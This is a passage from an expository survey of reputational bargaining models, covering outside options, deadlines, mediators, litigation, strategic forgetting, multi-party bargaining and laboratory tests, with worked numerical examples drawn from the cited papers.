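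Political leaders are delegates too, and their voters may limit what they can concede. *Bargaining under almost complete information* (Basak, 2023) models two leaders negotiating over a policy, where public sentiment determines how far each can compromise before risking a challenge from within the party. If there is some chance that the leaders don't know which way sentiment leans, a war of attrition follows. A leader may ask for too much even after learning that the public favors the other side, because the opponent might not know it. As the chance that the leaders are uninformed shrinks to zero, they agree almost immediately on the policy they would have chosen if both had been fully informed. Basak adds that this result may not hold when public sentiment can take more than two forms.

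### A hidden choice before the talks

In *Reputational Bargaining and Inefficient Technology Adoption*, Harry Pei and Maren Vairo study a seller who decides whether to pay for a technology that lowers production costs, then bargains over the price with an equally patient buyer. This decision affects how hard the seller can bargain. Obstinate types are rare on both sides and can make almost any demand.

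Suppose the good is worth 1 to the buyer. It costs the seller 0.7 to make with the old technology and 0.1 with the new one, which costs 0.4 to adopt. Adoption saves 0.6, more than it costs. If the buyer can see which technology the seller uses, the two settle on a price halfway between the production cost and 1. The price is 0.85 with the old technology, for a profit of 0.15, and 0.55 with the new one, for a profit of 0.45 before the cost of adoption. The extra 0.30 doesn't cover that cost, so the seller keeps the old technology.

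Secrecy would solve this problem if the buyer, unable to see the technology, offered 0.85 either way. The seller would then keep the full saving of 0.6 and adopt. But a buyer who expects the seller to adopt will be tempted to offer only 0.55. A seller who has adopted can accept that price, while one who hasn't would lose money on every sale, and so can truthfully refuse and hold out for the buyer's whole value of 1.

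Sellers with low costs would like to imitate the refusal, because selling at 1 would bring them 0.9 instead of 0.45. To deter them, the delay before the buyer agrees to that price has to destroy at least half the value of the 0.9, and the sellers who really can't accept less bear that delay.

Pei and Vairo show that in equilibrium the buyer sometimes makes the low offer and the seller sometimes fails to adopt the technology, even though adoption would be efficient. This happens only when the saving is large. When the saving is small, any offer low enough to separate the two kinds of seller is unprofitable for the buyer, and the seller almost always adopts. A more valuable technology may therefore be adopted less often, and the opportunity to adopt it can reduce total surplus.

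Pei and Vairo note that their conclusions extend to a seller who can deliberately become less efficient before the talks. The buyer responds to how often sellers in general make that choice, so one seller's hidden choice doesn't affect the buyer's offer, just as Ana's secret obstinacy doesn't affect Ben.

Pei and Vairo cite Bt cotton as a possible application. Buyers can't easily distinguish this pest-resistant crop from ordinary cotton. In a sample from Punjab, Pakistan, only 62% of major landholding households had adopted it. Fear of losing the gains to buyers may have played a part, though they acknowledge that some farmers may have lacked access to credit.

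## Outside options, deadlines and mediators

In the disputes so far, Ana and Ben could only hold out or concede. Real bargainers often have other options, such as turning to another buyer, waiting for a closing date, calling in a mediator or going to court. Each affects what Ben does when he suspects that Ana is obstinate, and therefore what she gains by seeming obstinate.

### Walking away

An *outside option* is a payoff a bargainer can get at any time by quitting the talks, such as the salary in a rival job offer. Suppose Ana and Ben each have an outside option worth 0.35. They are equally patient and would split the surplus evenly if both were known to be flexible. Obstinate types on either side demand 0.7.

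If Ben becomes convinced that Ana is obstinate, he quits, because quitting gives him 0.35 and accepting her demand leaves him only 0.3. A flexible Ana would then get only 0.35, when she could have had about 0.5 by showing that she is flexible, so she will drop the pretence before the date on which Ben would leave. But then anyone still insisting on 0.7 shortly before that date must be obstinate, and Ben has no reason to wait until then. He leaves earlier, so a flexible Ana has to reveal herself earlier, and the argument repeats until no time is left for bluffing.

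Compte and Jehiel (2002), in *On the Role of Outside Options in Bargaining with Obstinate Parties*, proved that this game has a single equilibrium, in which each flexible bargainer reveals that they are flexible as soon as possible. With a 1% chance of obstinacy on each side, a flexible Ana expects a payoff of just under 0.5. An obstinate Ana never gets the 0.7 she demands from a flexible Ben, because he walks out.

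If both outside options fall to 0.25, bluffing can succeed again, because Ben, once convinced that Ana is obstinate, would rather accept the 0.3 she offers than leave. The war of attrition returns. If their reputations are equal, each flexible bargainer expects 0.3, and the other 0.4 is lost to delay. The higher outside option is therefore worth 0.2 to each of them, even though two flexible people would never use it.

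The effect of an outside option depends on whether quitting is better than giving in, which is also why the fallback outcome would matter in a bargain over an AI's values. Under Fanning and Wolitzky's full condition, each player must prefer its own obstinate demand to the normal split, the normal split to the outside option, and the outside option to what an obstinate opponent leaves. Compte and Jehiel reach a similar conclusion when the outside options become available only later, or when only one party has one. In an experiment that Fanning and Wolitzky cite, outside options reduced the imitation of greedy demands, but subjects also walked out too often.

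### Moderate obstinacy survives

The ranking fails if some obstinate people demand less. An obstinate Ana who demands 0.6 leaves Ben 0.4, which is more than his outside option of 0.35, so he would give in rather than quit. A flexible Ana can therefore gain by imitating her. The outside option only rules out demands above 0.65.

Flexible bargainers who can choose among many obstinate types to imitate already avoid such demands. When obstinacy is rare, equally patient bargainers offer each other about half. Fanning and Wolitzky conclude that Compte and Jehiel's critique matters most when there are few obstinate types, all fairly aggressive.

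Jack Fanning's *Outside Options, Reputations, and the Partial Success of the Coase Conjecture* (2026) examines the case of many types. A seller names a price, and a buyer can accept it, name a lower one or leave. Fanning's 2022 draft shows that flexible bargainers always imitate obstinate ones in this model, unlike in Compte and Jehiel's. If the seller knows the good's value to the buyer, v, and the buyer's outside option, w, the two agree almost at once on a price near the smaller of v/2 and v − w.

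Suppose a good is worth 1 to the buyer and nothing to the seller. If the buyer's outside option is 0.35, the price is about 0.5, the same as with no outside option, because the buyer gets more than 0.35 from the deal and can't credibly threaten to leave. If the outside option is 0.6, the price falls to 0.4, just enough to keep the buyer from leaving. If 0.35 is instead the buyer's fallback outcome under Nash's rule, the buyer gets 0.35 plus half of the remaining 0.65, or 0.675. A payoff that someone can get only by ending the talks therefore affects the outcome less than the same payoff does as a fallback in Nash's formula.

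Fanning's main result concerns a seller who doesn't know the buyer's outside option. Suppose the good is still worth 1 and the outside option is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The seller can charge about 0.5. The half of buyers whose outside options are worth more than that leave, the rest accept, and the seller earns about 0.25 on average. The Coase conjecture suggests that the seller would have to treat every buyer as the toughest possible one and charge almost nothing.

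Buyers who can do better elsewhere leave, and those who stay will eventually pay. At a price of 0.5, a buyer who stays gets 0.5, but a buyer who insists on a lower price offers the seller less than that. Because the buyer's offer is less generous than the seller's, the buyer loses the race and gives in at the start. Some gains from trade are still lost. For example, a buyer with an outside option of 0.6 leaves, although a price of 0.3 would have made both sides better off.

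### Returning to the market

So far the value of leaving has been fixed, but in a labor market it depends on how the next negotiation is likely to go. In a model by Alp Atakan and Mehmet Ekmekci that Fanning and Wolitzky summarize, firms and workers meet at random and bargain over one unit. Either can return to the market to look for another partner. Each side has one obstinate type, which also returns to the market once it is convinced that its opponent is obstinate.

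Suppose both obstinate types demand 0.7 and finding a new partner takes almost no time. If workers often conceded at the start of a negotiation, a firm that met a stubborn worker could leave and soon find one who conceded immediately. Leaving would then be worth more than the 0.3 the firm would get by conceding, so firms would never concede, and the war of attrition could not continue. In equilibrium, therefore, neither side concedes at the start.

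In Abreu and Gul's model, those initial concessions eliminate delay when obstinacy is rare. Without them, if firms and workers enter the market at the same rate, each flexible bargainer expects 0.3 and the remaining 0.4 is lost, however rare obstinate types are. Easy access to other partners therefore does not protect people from obstinacy, because those partners are bluffing too. Fanning and Wolitzky caution that a richer set of obstinate types might reduce the loss.

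A bargainer may also try to gain by threatening to leave. In *'Take it or Leave it' Offers* (Ozyurt, 2015), a flexible negotiator can create a deadline by imitating an obstinate type who refuses further concessions and will walk out unless the other side accepts.

### Deadlines

Many deadlines come from outside the negotiation, and the parties may not know exactly when they will fall. *Reputational Bargaining and Deadlines* (Fanning, 2016) models a deadline that arrives at a random moment within a limited period. If the parties have not agreed by then, both get nothing.

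This adds a second cost of waiting. Let h be the chance per unit of time that the deadline arrives, given that it hasn't yet. By waiting, bargainer i loses interest on the other side's offer and also risks losing the offer altogether, so the concession rate that keeps i indifferent becomes

λ_j = (r_i + h)(1 − α_j) / (α_i + α_j − 1).

Suppose the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the coming year. With one day of the year left, h is one per day, or 365 per year. If Ana's discount rate is 5% and Ben's is 10%, their combined rates are 365.05 and 365.10. Ana's greater patience would earn her two thirds of the surplus without a deadline, but here it makes almost no difference.

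When obstinacy is rare, the contest can last until this late stage. If both sides demand 0.6, have a discount rate of 10% and are obstinate with probability 1%, a flexible person might hold out until 40 days before the end of the year. If the probability is one in a million, they might hold out until about ten hours before. At that point both sides face nearly the same risk of losing everything, and the side making the less generous offer loses the race. Fanning proves that as fixed-demand obstinate types become rare, the outcome approaches the Nash solution however patient the players are, which for Ana and Ben means half each.

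The result depends on obstinate people repeating the same demand. If some of them adjust their demands as the deadline nears, the outcome approaches what the two bargainers would agree on by alternating offers under the same deadline, and patience can again affect the outcome. In Abreu and Pearce's model, such types did not change the limit.

The formula also explains why so many deals come at the last minute. Suppose Ana and Ben know that the deadline will fall in the last week of the year, but not exactly when. For the first 51 weeks, waiting costs them only interest, and they settle in 32% of cases, or less than 1% a week. In the last week, the risk of losing the deal makes both concede much faster, and another 54% settle. The remaining 14% miss the deadline, nearly always because two flexible people waited too long. If one side looked clearly weaker, it would sometimes give in at the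 start, producing a second cluster of agreements there.

### Waiting for news

A known date can also cause delay if it will bring news about which side is stronger. Fanning and Wolitzky describe a model from Fanning's *No Compromise* (2018) in which the cost of waiting may change on a certain date, but neither side knows in which direction. For example, two political parties might be negotiating a budget before an election that will determine how much each suffers from a deadlock.

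Suppose the election is a year away and both discount rates are 10% until then. Afterwards one party will lose ten times as much from delay as the other, and each is equally likely to be that party. Obstinacy is very rare, the greediest obstinate types demand 0.8, and both parties demand 0.8. After the election, the party that loses more from delay gives in and gets 0.2, while the other gets 0.8. Each party therefore expects 0.5 on average a year from now, which is worth 0.45 today.

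Both would prefer an even split today. But suppose Ana's party cuts its demand to 0.5. If Ben's party waits, it gets 0.8 if it wins the election and can still accept 0.5 if it loses. Waiting is now worth 0.59 to Ben's party, more than the 0.5 it is offered, so it refuses. The compromise offer protects Ben's party against losing the election and reduces Ana's party's expected share to 0.32. To get an immediate agreement, Ana's party would have to offer 0.66, which leaves it only 0.34. It does better by continuing to demand 0.8.

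Fanning shows that this kind of delay often persists even when obstinate types are vanishingly rare and can make almost any fixed demand. A flexible bargainer demands too much because circumstances may soon make the other side give in.

### A mediator who sometimes stays silent

Bargainers in a deadlock hesitate to suggest a compromise because doing so would show that they are flexible. A mediator might avoid this problem by asking each side privately whether it would accept one. John Dunlop, a veteran mediator and former US labor secretary, described a practice in which the mediator gets each side to accept a package separately and then tells them that they have an agreement. If only one side accepts, the other does not find out.

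Fanning first studied a mediator who always announces a deal once both sides have accepted it, and proved in *Mediation in reputational bargaining* (2019) that such a mediator never changes the outcome. Suppose Ana and Ben each demand 0.75 and the mediator proposes an even split. If Ana accepts and hears nothing, she knows that Ben refused and is probably obstinate, so she concedes immediately. A flexible Ben foresees this and refuses, because she will then soon give him 0.75 instead of the 0.5 he would get by accepting. Ana refuses for the same reason.

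The published version, *Mediation in Reputational Bargaining* (Fanning, 2021), concludes that this kind of mediation can help, but only if the mediator sometimes fails to suggest a deal that both sides have accepted. A side that has accepted and heard nothing then can't be sure that the other refused, so it still has a reason to hold out. This makes it less attractive for the other side to refuse and wait for a concession.

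In the 2019 draft's example, the demands are 0.75 and each side is obstinate with probability 25%. The mediator can announce an accepted deal 79% of the time and suppress it the other 21%. After a silence, a flexible Ana thinks Ben is obstinate with probability 62%, rather than the 100% she would infer if every accepted deal were announced, and an ordinary war of attrition follows. If the mediator announced deals more often, silence would be stronger evidence of obstinacy, the contest after it would be shorter, and a flexible side would gain by refusing the deal and waiting for 0.75.

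| Chance that each side is obstinate | No mediator | Mediator who sometimes stays silent | Flexible people can identify each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.38 |

The figures are a flexible bargainer's expected shares. In the last column, two flexible bargainers split evenly at once, and a flexible bargainer concedes immediately to an obstinate one.

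This simple procedure stops working when obstinacy is too common. Contests are then short, so a flexible Ana can expect to get nearly everything she demands soon if Ben is flexible too. To persuade her to accept in private, the mediator would have to offer her almost 0.75, and Ben the same.

Fanning (2023), in *Optimal Dynamic Mediation*, worked out the best a mediator can do. The mediator immediately asks both sides whether they are flexible but waits before suggesting agreements. Agreements between two flexible people tend to come early. If only Ana says she is flexible, the mediator delays telling her to give in, because otherwise a flexible Ben could claim to be obstinate and collect 0.75 at once. In the draft's example with a 50% chance of obstinacy, this mediation raises a flexible person's expected share from 0.30 to 0.32.

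When the two sides are alike and care only about the average amount they receive, the draft finds that even the best mediator helps only if the probability of obstinacy is lower than the share each side demands. If each side demands 0.75, that probability must be below 75%. The condition is easier to meet when the demands are further apart. If the bargainers dislike risk, a mediator can always help, because they prefer a guaranteed half to a contest that could leave them with either 0.75 or 0.25.

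An arbitrator can do more than a mediator because an arbitrator can impose an outcome. Suppose the arbitrator rules that two people who both claim to be obstinate get no deal. With demands of 0.75 and a 50% chance of obstinacy, a flexible Ana expects 0.375 if she tells the truth. If she lies, she gets 0.75 half the time and nothing otherwise, so she still expects 0.375. She therefore has no reason to lie, and there is no delay. A mediator can't enforce such a ruling, because Ana and Ben remain free to make their own deal.

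Mediation seems to work in practice. Fanning cites an experiment by Emery and colleagues in which 89% of contested custody cases randomly assigned to mediation settled out of court, compared with 28% of the others. But mediators may also help by calming people down or getting them to agree on the facts, which the model leaves out, so the experiment doesn't show that they succeed by suppressing some agreements.

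### The right to go to court

A court can reveal whether a bargainer's claim has merit. Ekmekci and Zhang (2025), in *Reputational Bargaining with External Resolution Opportunities*, assume that obstinate people are *justified*, meaning they would win in court against a flexible opponent. Suppose only Ana can sue. If she is justified, she needs time to gather evidence and sues as soon as she has it. If she is flexible, she can bluff by suing at any time. Ben then either yields or pays to defend himself.

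The right to sue can work against Ana because it gives Ben a new way to judge her. A justified Ana would probably have sued by now, so each month without a lawsuit makes her look less justified. When her reputation is low, this reduces its growth rate from λ_A to about λ_A − γ, where γ is the rate at which a justified Ana obtains the evidence.

Suppose Ana and Ben both have a discount rate of 10%, and Ana demands 0.5 while Ben demands 0.9. Without a court, her reputation grows at 12.5% a year and his at 2.5%, so his larger demand makes him lose the race. Now suppose a justified Ana would find her evidence after two years on average, so γ is 0.5. Her reputation can no longer grow from a low level, because not suing lowers it faster than persisting raises it. If justified claims are rare, she has to concede at the start and accept 0.1.

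She can do somewhat better with a smaller demand. When justified claims are rare and almost any demand is possible, Ekmekci and Zhang prove that her share approaches

r_B / (max{r_A, γ} + r_B).

If evidence takes ten years or longer to arrive on average, she still gets half. If it takes two years, she gets one sixth, and if it takes one year, one eleventh. Contrary to the usual result that greed loses the race, Ben's best demand is now the greediest one available, because a larger gap between the demands slows all concessions and leaves more time for the lack of a lawsuit to damage her reputation.

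Access to a court can help a flexible Ana when justified claims are more common. If she would sue as a bluff more often than a justified Ana would sue, not suing is evidence that she is justified, so her reputation grows faster. This happens only for a middle range of initial reputations, and may not happen at all if suing costs her a lot or defending costs Ben little. If a bluffer takes as long to find a lawyer as a justified Ana does, the right to sue never helps a flexible Ana.

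California, Illinois and Texas bar lawyers from threatening criminal or disciplinary action to gain an advantage in settlement talks, partly because such threats seem unfairly powerful. In this model, the power to threaten can weaken whoever has it, because the other side notices when that person doesn't act. This holds only if Ben knows roughly how soon a justified opponent would have acted.

A bargainer can also promise in advance to contest every challenge, as the members of a defense alliance do. This makes bluffing pointless, but he then has to fight justified claims he would otherwise have settled. Ekmekci and Zhang find that the promise can help him if people initially think he is unlikely to be justified, and hurt him if they think he is likely to be.

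If both sides can go to court often, delay may persist even when justified claims are very rare. The 2021 version of Ekmekci and Zhang's paper describes equilibria in which reputations stop growing and the negotiation has no final date. Each side challenges and concedes at rates that leave the other no more certain that its claim is justified.

### Forgetting on purpose

A reputation for obstinacy works only on someone who remembers how long the other side has held out. In *Conditional Recall*, Schlegel and Sun (2025) ask what happens if a bargainer can choose to forget. In their example, a carpet seller asks $10,000 for a rug that is worth $2,000 to the seller and $12,000 to the buyer. The buyer offers $4,000, so each side demands 80% of the $10,000 surplus. Either might be stubborn, and in Abreu and Gul's equilibrium a flexible buyer expects a gain of only $2,000.

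Now the seller watches the buyer take a pill that keeps erasing the buyer's memory of how the talks have gone. The buyer still knows the rules and the prices but can't tell whether the seller has held out for a minute or a month, so holding out can't make the buyer any more convinced that the seller is stubborn. Schlegel and Sun construct an equilibrium in which this buyer never raises the offer and a flexible seller, seeing no point in waiting, accepts $4,000. The buyer's gain rises from $2,000 to $8,000.

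The seller has to see the buyer take the pill, just as Schelling's house seller has to know about the buyer's bet. Forgetting also hurts the buyer if the seller really is stubborn. A buyer with a memory would eventually pay $10,000 and still gain $2,000, while the forgetful buyer never makes a deal. Schlegel and Sun don't show that their equilibrium is the only one, so the example shows only that forgetting could defeat a reputation.

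Sometimes forgetting helps only if a whole group does it. Schlegel and Sun imagine a gang that extorts one business a day and kills any owner who offers too little, so that later owners will pay. One owner who forgets the earlier murders is still in danger, because the gang wants to frighten the rest. If all the owners visibly forget, and none of them will remember what happens to the next one, killing no longer builds the gang's reputation, so each owner can safely offer a small amount.

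People can't erase their memories at will or prove that they have. Schlegel and Sun suggest that AI agents could do both by running inside secure hardware that lets outsiders check which program is running and confirm that it deletes its data. Such hardware is known to be vulnerable to some attacks, including ones that infer secrets from timing or patterns of memory use. An opponent who suspected a hidden copy of the record would again have a reason to hold out.

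## Bargaining among more than two parties

When Ana and Ben bargain alone, either can block a deal. If Cara joins them and all three have to agree, she can hold up the other two by being obstinate, but if any two can settle, Ana and Ben can leave her out.

Theory offers fewer results for bargaining among more than two parties, and the existing ones come from special cases. Miettinen and Vanberg (2023) explain in *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* that the models soon become unmanageable because each party must track everyone else's reputation and revise it after each proposal and refusal. Fanning and Wolitzky list a tractable model of such bargaining among their open questions.

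### When everyone has to agree

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cara each demand 0.4 of one unit, and nobody gets anything until all three agree. Their demands exceed the surplus by 0.2, so one of them has to settle for 0.2 while the other two get 0.4 each. Each player gets the same 0.4 no matter which of the other two concedes.

*An N-person war of attrition with the possibility of a noncompromising type* (Kambe, 2019) solves contests with these two features for any number of players. Its main example is a group that needs one volunteer for a task. Some members may be unable to do the task but can't prove it, and they correspond to the obstinate types.

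Each player has a threshold, the rate at which the others together must concede to make waiting worthwhile:

b_i = r_i(V_i − c_i) / c_i,

where V_i is what player i gets if somebody else concedes and c_i is what i gives up by conceding. At a discount rate of 10% a year, Cara loses 0.02 a year in interest by refusing 0.2, and she gains 0.2 if Ana or Ben gives in. Her threshold is therefore 0.1 a year. If all three are alike, each concedes at a rate of 0.05.

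A flexible person then expects 0.2, the same as they would get by conceding on the first day, and delay wastes 0.4 of the surplus. Delay wastes half as much between two evenly matched people whose demands together exceed the surplus by 0.2.

In a two-person contest, both sides always have some chance of conceding. Kambe found that with three or more players, some may wait while the others try to outlast each other. The table gives the outcomes for several sets of reputations.

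| Reputations of Ana, Ben and Cara | How the contest starts | Ana expects | Ben expects | Cara expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, 1%, 1% | All three may concede | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1%, 1%, 2% | Cara waits for 7 years | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| 1%, 1%, 50% | Cara waits for 39 years | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| 1%, 2%, 2% | Ana concedes at once, 50% | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

In the second row, Ana and Ben each concede at a rate of 0.1 a year until their reputations match Cara's. Then Cara starts conceding too, and each of the three concedes at 0.05 a year. The combined rate falls from 0.2 to 0.15, and Kambe proves that it can never rise during a contest.

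Doubling Cara's reputation raises her share by 0.06. In the two-person dispute over the same 0.2, doubling Ana's reputation raised her share by 0.10, because Ben then often gave in immediately. Here neither Ana nor Ben gives in at the start, because each hopes the other will. Even if both were certain that Cara would never give in, she would expect only 0.27. She does better when one of the others is clearly the weakest, as in the last row, but then Ben gains as much as she does.

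Adding another party can also change who gives in. Suppose a task is worth twice what it costs the volunteer, and each member of the group has a 1% chance of being unable to do it. If there are two members, with discount rates of 12% and 10%, the less patient one volunteers immediately with probability 54%. Adding a third member identical to the more patient one raises this to 78%. The third member lowers the others' rates of volunteering by the same amount, which is a proportionally larger drop for the impatient member, whose rate was already the lowest. The impatient member must therefore be more likely to volunteer immediately. Kambe shows that this holds when the members are fairly similar, but that an additional member can have the opposite effect when they are not.

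If one person is impatient enough, the contest can end almost immediately. Suppose Ana's discount rate is 25%, Ben's and Cara's are 10%, and all three have the same reputation. If Ana is flexible, she is certain to concede at once. This could never happen in a two-person contest, because Ben would take her refusal to concede as proof that she was obstinate and give in, so she would do better to refuse. With three people, Ben and Cara would also conclude that she was obstinate, but each would then wait for the other to concede. Their combined rate of concession would be only 0.2 a year, which is too slow for Ana.

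These results cover only disputes that one concession can settle. If all three parties demanded 0.6, at least two would have to concede before any agreement was possible. Kambe leaves such disputes to later work.

### When a majority is enough

Miettinen and Vanberg compare the two rules using a simpler kind of commitment in place of reputation. In each round, everyone announces a minimum share. Each announcement becomes binding with the same probability, and everyone can see which ones did. A randomly chosen member, whose own announcement no longer counts, then proposes a division. If the proposal fails, a new round begins.

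Suppose announcements bind with probability 40%, and one unit received a round later is worth 0.9 today. Under unanimity, the three players each announce a demand of 0.41. They reach a deal unless both responders are bound, which happens 16% of the time and means the round ends without agreement. The average loss from delay is only about 2% of the surplus. When announcements bind less than half the time, every equilibrium carries some risk of delay.

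Larger groups can do much worse. In the most aggressive equilibrium for ten people, with the same numbers, each announces 0.65. A round produces a deal only if at least eight of the nine responders are free to accept less, which happens 7% of the time. Delay then destroys 57% of the surplus. Miettinen and Vanberg find that unanimity allows both efficient and wasteful equilibria when rounds follow one another very quickly.

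Under majority rule, the three players gain nothing from committing to a demand. Each expects an average of one third in the next round, which is worth 0.3 today, so the proposer offers one player 0.3 for a vote, keeps 0.7 and gives the third player nothing. Suppose Cara is the proposer. If Ana insists on 0.4, Cara makes her offer to Ben. If Ana and Ben both insist on 0.4, either could lower the demand to 0.39 and be sure of Cara's offer. They undercut each other until neither demands more than 0.3.

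The same thing happens under any rule short of unanimity, even one that requires all but one member to agree. Because the proposer can always leave somebody out, the members compete to be included and reach agreement in the first round.

Reputations for obstinacy seem to have a similar effect. *Efficiency and surplus distribution in majoritarian reputational bargaining* (Ma 2020) analyzes three players under majority rule. According to Fanning and Wolitzky, a player in this model may benefit from a lower reputation for obstinacy by being included in more winning coalitions. Suppose looking tougher would raise Ana's share in a winning coalition from 0.3 to 0.4 but cut her chance of being in one from 80% to 50%. Her expected share would fall from 0.24 to 0.20.

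Obstinacy isn't always a handicap in Ma's model, though. Miettinen and Vanberg report that a player's payoff both rises and falls as the probability of obstinacy increases, and that at least one equilibrium is efficient.

Majority rule doesn't always favor the person the others are courting. *Multilateral War of Attrition with Majority Rule* (Eraslan, Evdokimov and Niu, 2023) studies a chair and two rivals with fixed, incompatible demands. The chair can concede to either rival, but the rivals can concede only to the chair, and a single concession ends the bargaining. Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser note that the chair can do worse here than in two-person bargaining.

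### One reputation in two disputes

A government may negotiate with two groups of creditors at once, or a firm with two unions. Each dispute has its own surplus, and either can end without the other. Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser ask what happens if the party involved in both disputes has the same reputation in each.

Suppose Ana has one dispute with Ben and another with Cara. She is either obstinate in both disputes or flexible in both, and everyone sees every concession. Ben and Cara each have their own reputation. All three have a discount rate of 10% and demand 0.6 of whatever they are dividing.

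If Ana concedes to Ben, Cara learns that Ana is flexible. Cara might still be obstinate, so Ana has to concede to her immediately as well, as in Myerson's one-sided game. Ana therefore cannot concede to only one of them. If Ben concedes to Ana, Cara learns nothing about Ana, and the two women continue in an ordinary two-person contest.

The model has a single equilibrium. As long as nobody gives in, all three reputations for stubbornness rise until they reach 100% at the same moment. Everyone's expected payoff is the same as in two unconnected disputes unless Ben or Cara alone has the highest reputation of the three.

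Suppose Ben's reputation is 4%, Ana's is 2% and Cara's is 1%, and each dispute is over one unit. If the disputes were unconnected, Ana would concede to Ben at once with probability one half, and Cara would concede to Ana at once with the same probability. When the disputes are linked, Ben can wait for the first three and a half years without conceding. By waiting, Ana now forgoes interest on the smaller shares she could have in both disputes, or 0.08 a year, while a concession by Cara still gains her only 0.2. Cara therefore has to concede at a rate of 0.4 a year to keep Ana waiting, twice the usual rate. Cara's reputation then grows so fast that she no longer needs to concede at the start, so Ana loses the immediate concession she would otherwise have received half the time.

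The next table compares flexible players' expected payoffs. In the last two columns, Ana and Ben divide three units instead of one.

| | Unconnected | Linked | Unconnected, Ben's dispute larger | Linked, Ben's dispute larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.90 | 0.80 | 1.70 | 1.60 |
| Ben | 0.50 | 0.44 | 1.50 | 1.43 |
| Cara | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.46 |

With more at stake against Ben, Ana has more to lose by conceding to Cara, so Cara has to concede even faster to keep her waiting. Ana's reputation is now the one that grows too slowly, and she has to give in to both opponents at the start with probability 29%. Cara, the weakest of the three, therefore gains from the dispute between Ana and Ben. Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser suggest that small holdout creditors may get unusually good terms from a government for this reason.

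If Ana were the least reputable of the three, the link would leave her total unchanged and shift some of Ben's gains to Cara. The link never makes her better off. Ana may still benefit from a higher reputation. With equal stakes, raising it from 1% to 2% gains her nothing when the disputes are linked, but would gain her 0.10 if they were unconnected. Raising it to 4%, the same as Ben's, brings her expected payoff to 0.95 and removes the disadvantage of the link.

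Ana's loss of 0.10 depends only on the ratios of the three reputations, so it would be the same if they were four, two and one in a million. However, everyone in this model has to demand 0.6. When two bargainers can choose their demands, the same small differences in reputation matter much less, and that may also be true with three.

Two variations are worse for Ana. If she has to settle with Ben before she can start bargaining with Cara, she may have to concede at the outset even though all three have the same reputation. The same is true if Cara can see that Ana and Ben have settled but not who gave in. An obstinate Ana could have settled only if Ben had conceded, so news of any settlement makes her look more flexible. Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser have only a numerical example for Ana against three opponents, in which she again loses and the weakest opponent gains.

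### Vetoes and large groups

An obstinate party can extract a larger share when the others can't reach a deal without it, but risks exclusion when they can. The voting rule alone may not show which situation applies. In Miettinen and Vanberg's model, the parties divide a fixed sum, so any vote can substitute for any other. If the project also needed Cara's land, she would have a veto under any voting rule. Majority rule also has a drawback, since the person left out gets nothing. Miettinen and Vanberg leave aside the harm a majority can do to those it outvotes.

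No model here combines lasting reputations, a choice of demands and a large number of parties. Kambe allows any number of players, but their demands are fixed and one concession must be enough to end the game. Miettinen and Vanberg also allow any number, but commitments last for one round and everyone knows who is bound. Piazolo and Vanberg (2024) examine how a vote against a proposal can signal toughness under each voting rule, but their game has three players and two periods.

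Larger groups are also more likely to include someone obstinate, which undermines the assumption that obstinacy is rare. If each person has an independent 1% chance of being obstinate, a group of a hundred has a 63% chance of including at least one such person, and a group of a thousand almost certainly includes several. A bargain over an AI's values might have millions of parties. If agreement had to be unanimous, ten obstinate people who each insisted on 15% of the surplus would make it impossible, however flexible everyone else was.

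## Laboratory tests of the model

Abreu and Gul's predictions depend on how common bargainers believe obstinacy to be, which is hard for a researcher to measure in a strike or a lawsuit. In a laboratory, the experimenter can supply the obstinate bargainers. Students bargain over small sums through computers, and some of their opponents are programs that always insist on the same demand. The students know that such programs exist, but not whether they are facing one.

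### Copying a stubborn computer

Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015) ran the main test, in a paper that shares the title *Bargaining and Reputation* with Abreu and Gul's. Two subjects stated their demands simultaneously. If the demands were incompatible, each subject repeatedly chose whether to insist or give in, and neither could change the original demand. This reproduced the war of attrition almost exactly. Subjects earned chances of winning a prize instead of money, which was meant to keep their attitudes to risk from affecting the result.

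Subjects who might face a computer with a fixed demand made that demand more often than a control group who faced only other people. The theory predicts this imitation. But Fanning and Wolitzky point out that many subjects still asked for an equal split instead of copying the computer. Embrey and colleagues also found that subjects made aggressive demands too often and that their contests lasted longer than predicted. The long contests may partly result from the aggressive demands, since both sides concede more slowly when their demands are further apart.

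Some subjects instead asked for very little. Embrey and colleagues call them complementary types because their opening demands are compatible with those of an obstinate opponent. For example, a demand of one third is compatible with an opponent's demand of two thirds. Abreu and Sethi's evolutionary model predicts that such people exist wherever greedy ones do.

A flexible bargainer would have little reason to open by asking for one third. If she asked for more and then conceded immediately, she would still get a third from someone who insists on two thirds, and she would get half from someone who asks for half. Embrey and colleagues suggest that the subjects who opened with one third wanted to avoid conflict, which would explain their demands without evolutionary pressure.

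Heggedal, Helland and Knutsen (2022), in *The Power of Outside Options in the Presence of Obstinate Types*, tested imitation in a setting closer to ordinary haggling. Their 392 subjects were students in Oslo and Copenhagen, who took turns making offers and could change their demands. Each refusal removed 10% of the amount they were dividing. Two selfish, flexible people who understood each other perfectly would agree at once, and whoever made the first offer would get 53%.

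In some treatments, each group of eight students included two robots that always demanded 70%, so a student had a 25% chance of facing a robot. Some treatments let either side walk out, which gave both sides a third of the current amount. This is more than the 30% a robot offers, so a student who is convinced of facing one should leave. By Compte and Jehiel's argument, students then gain nothing by imitating a robot.

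The table shows how students opened, leaving out the first three games, in which they were still learning.

| Opening demand | Robots, no exit | Robots and exit | No robots, no exit | No robots, exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two thirds | 45% | 13% | 11% | 10% |
| Between half and two thirds | 21% | 42% | 54% | 56% |
| Number of students | 96 | 96 | 40 | 40 |

The fall from 45% to 13% is strong evidence that students imitated the robots for strategic reasons. Students who could walk out received the same information about the robots but rarely made the robots' demand, so seeing the number 70 in the instructions can't explain the difference. Neither can the button for demanding exactly 70%, because every treatment had one.

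Without robots, about one student in ten asked for more than two thirds, whether or not anybody could walk out. If other students had been copying these naturally stubborn people, the right to leave should have discouraged the imitators. Heggedal and colleagues think that students did not imitate because, without robots to provide an example, they had no shared idea of what a stubborn person would demand.

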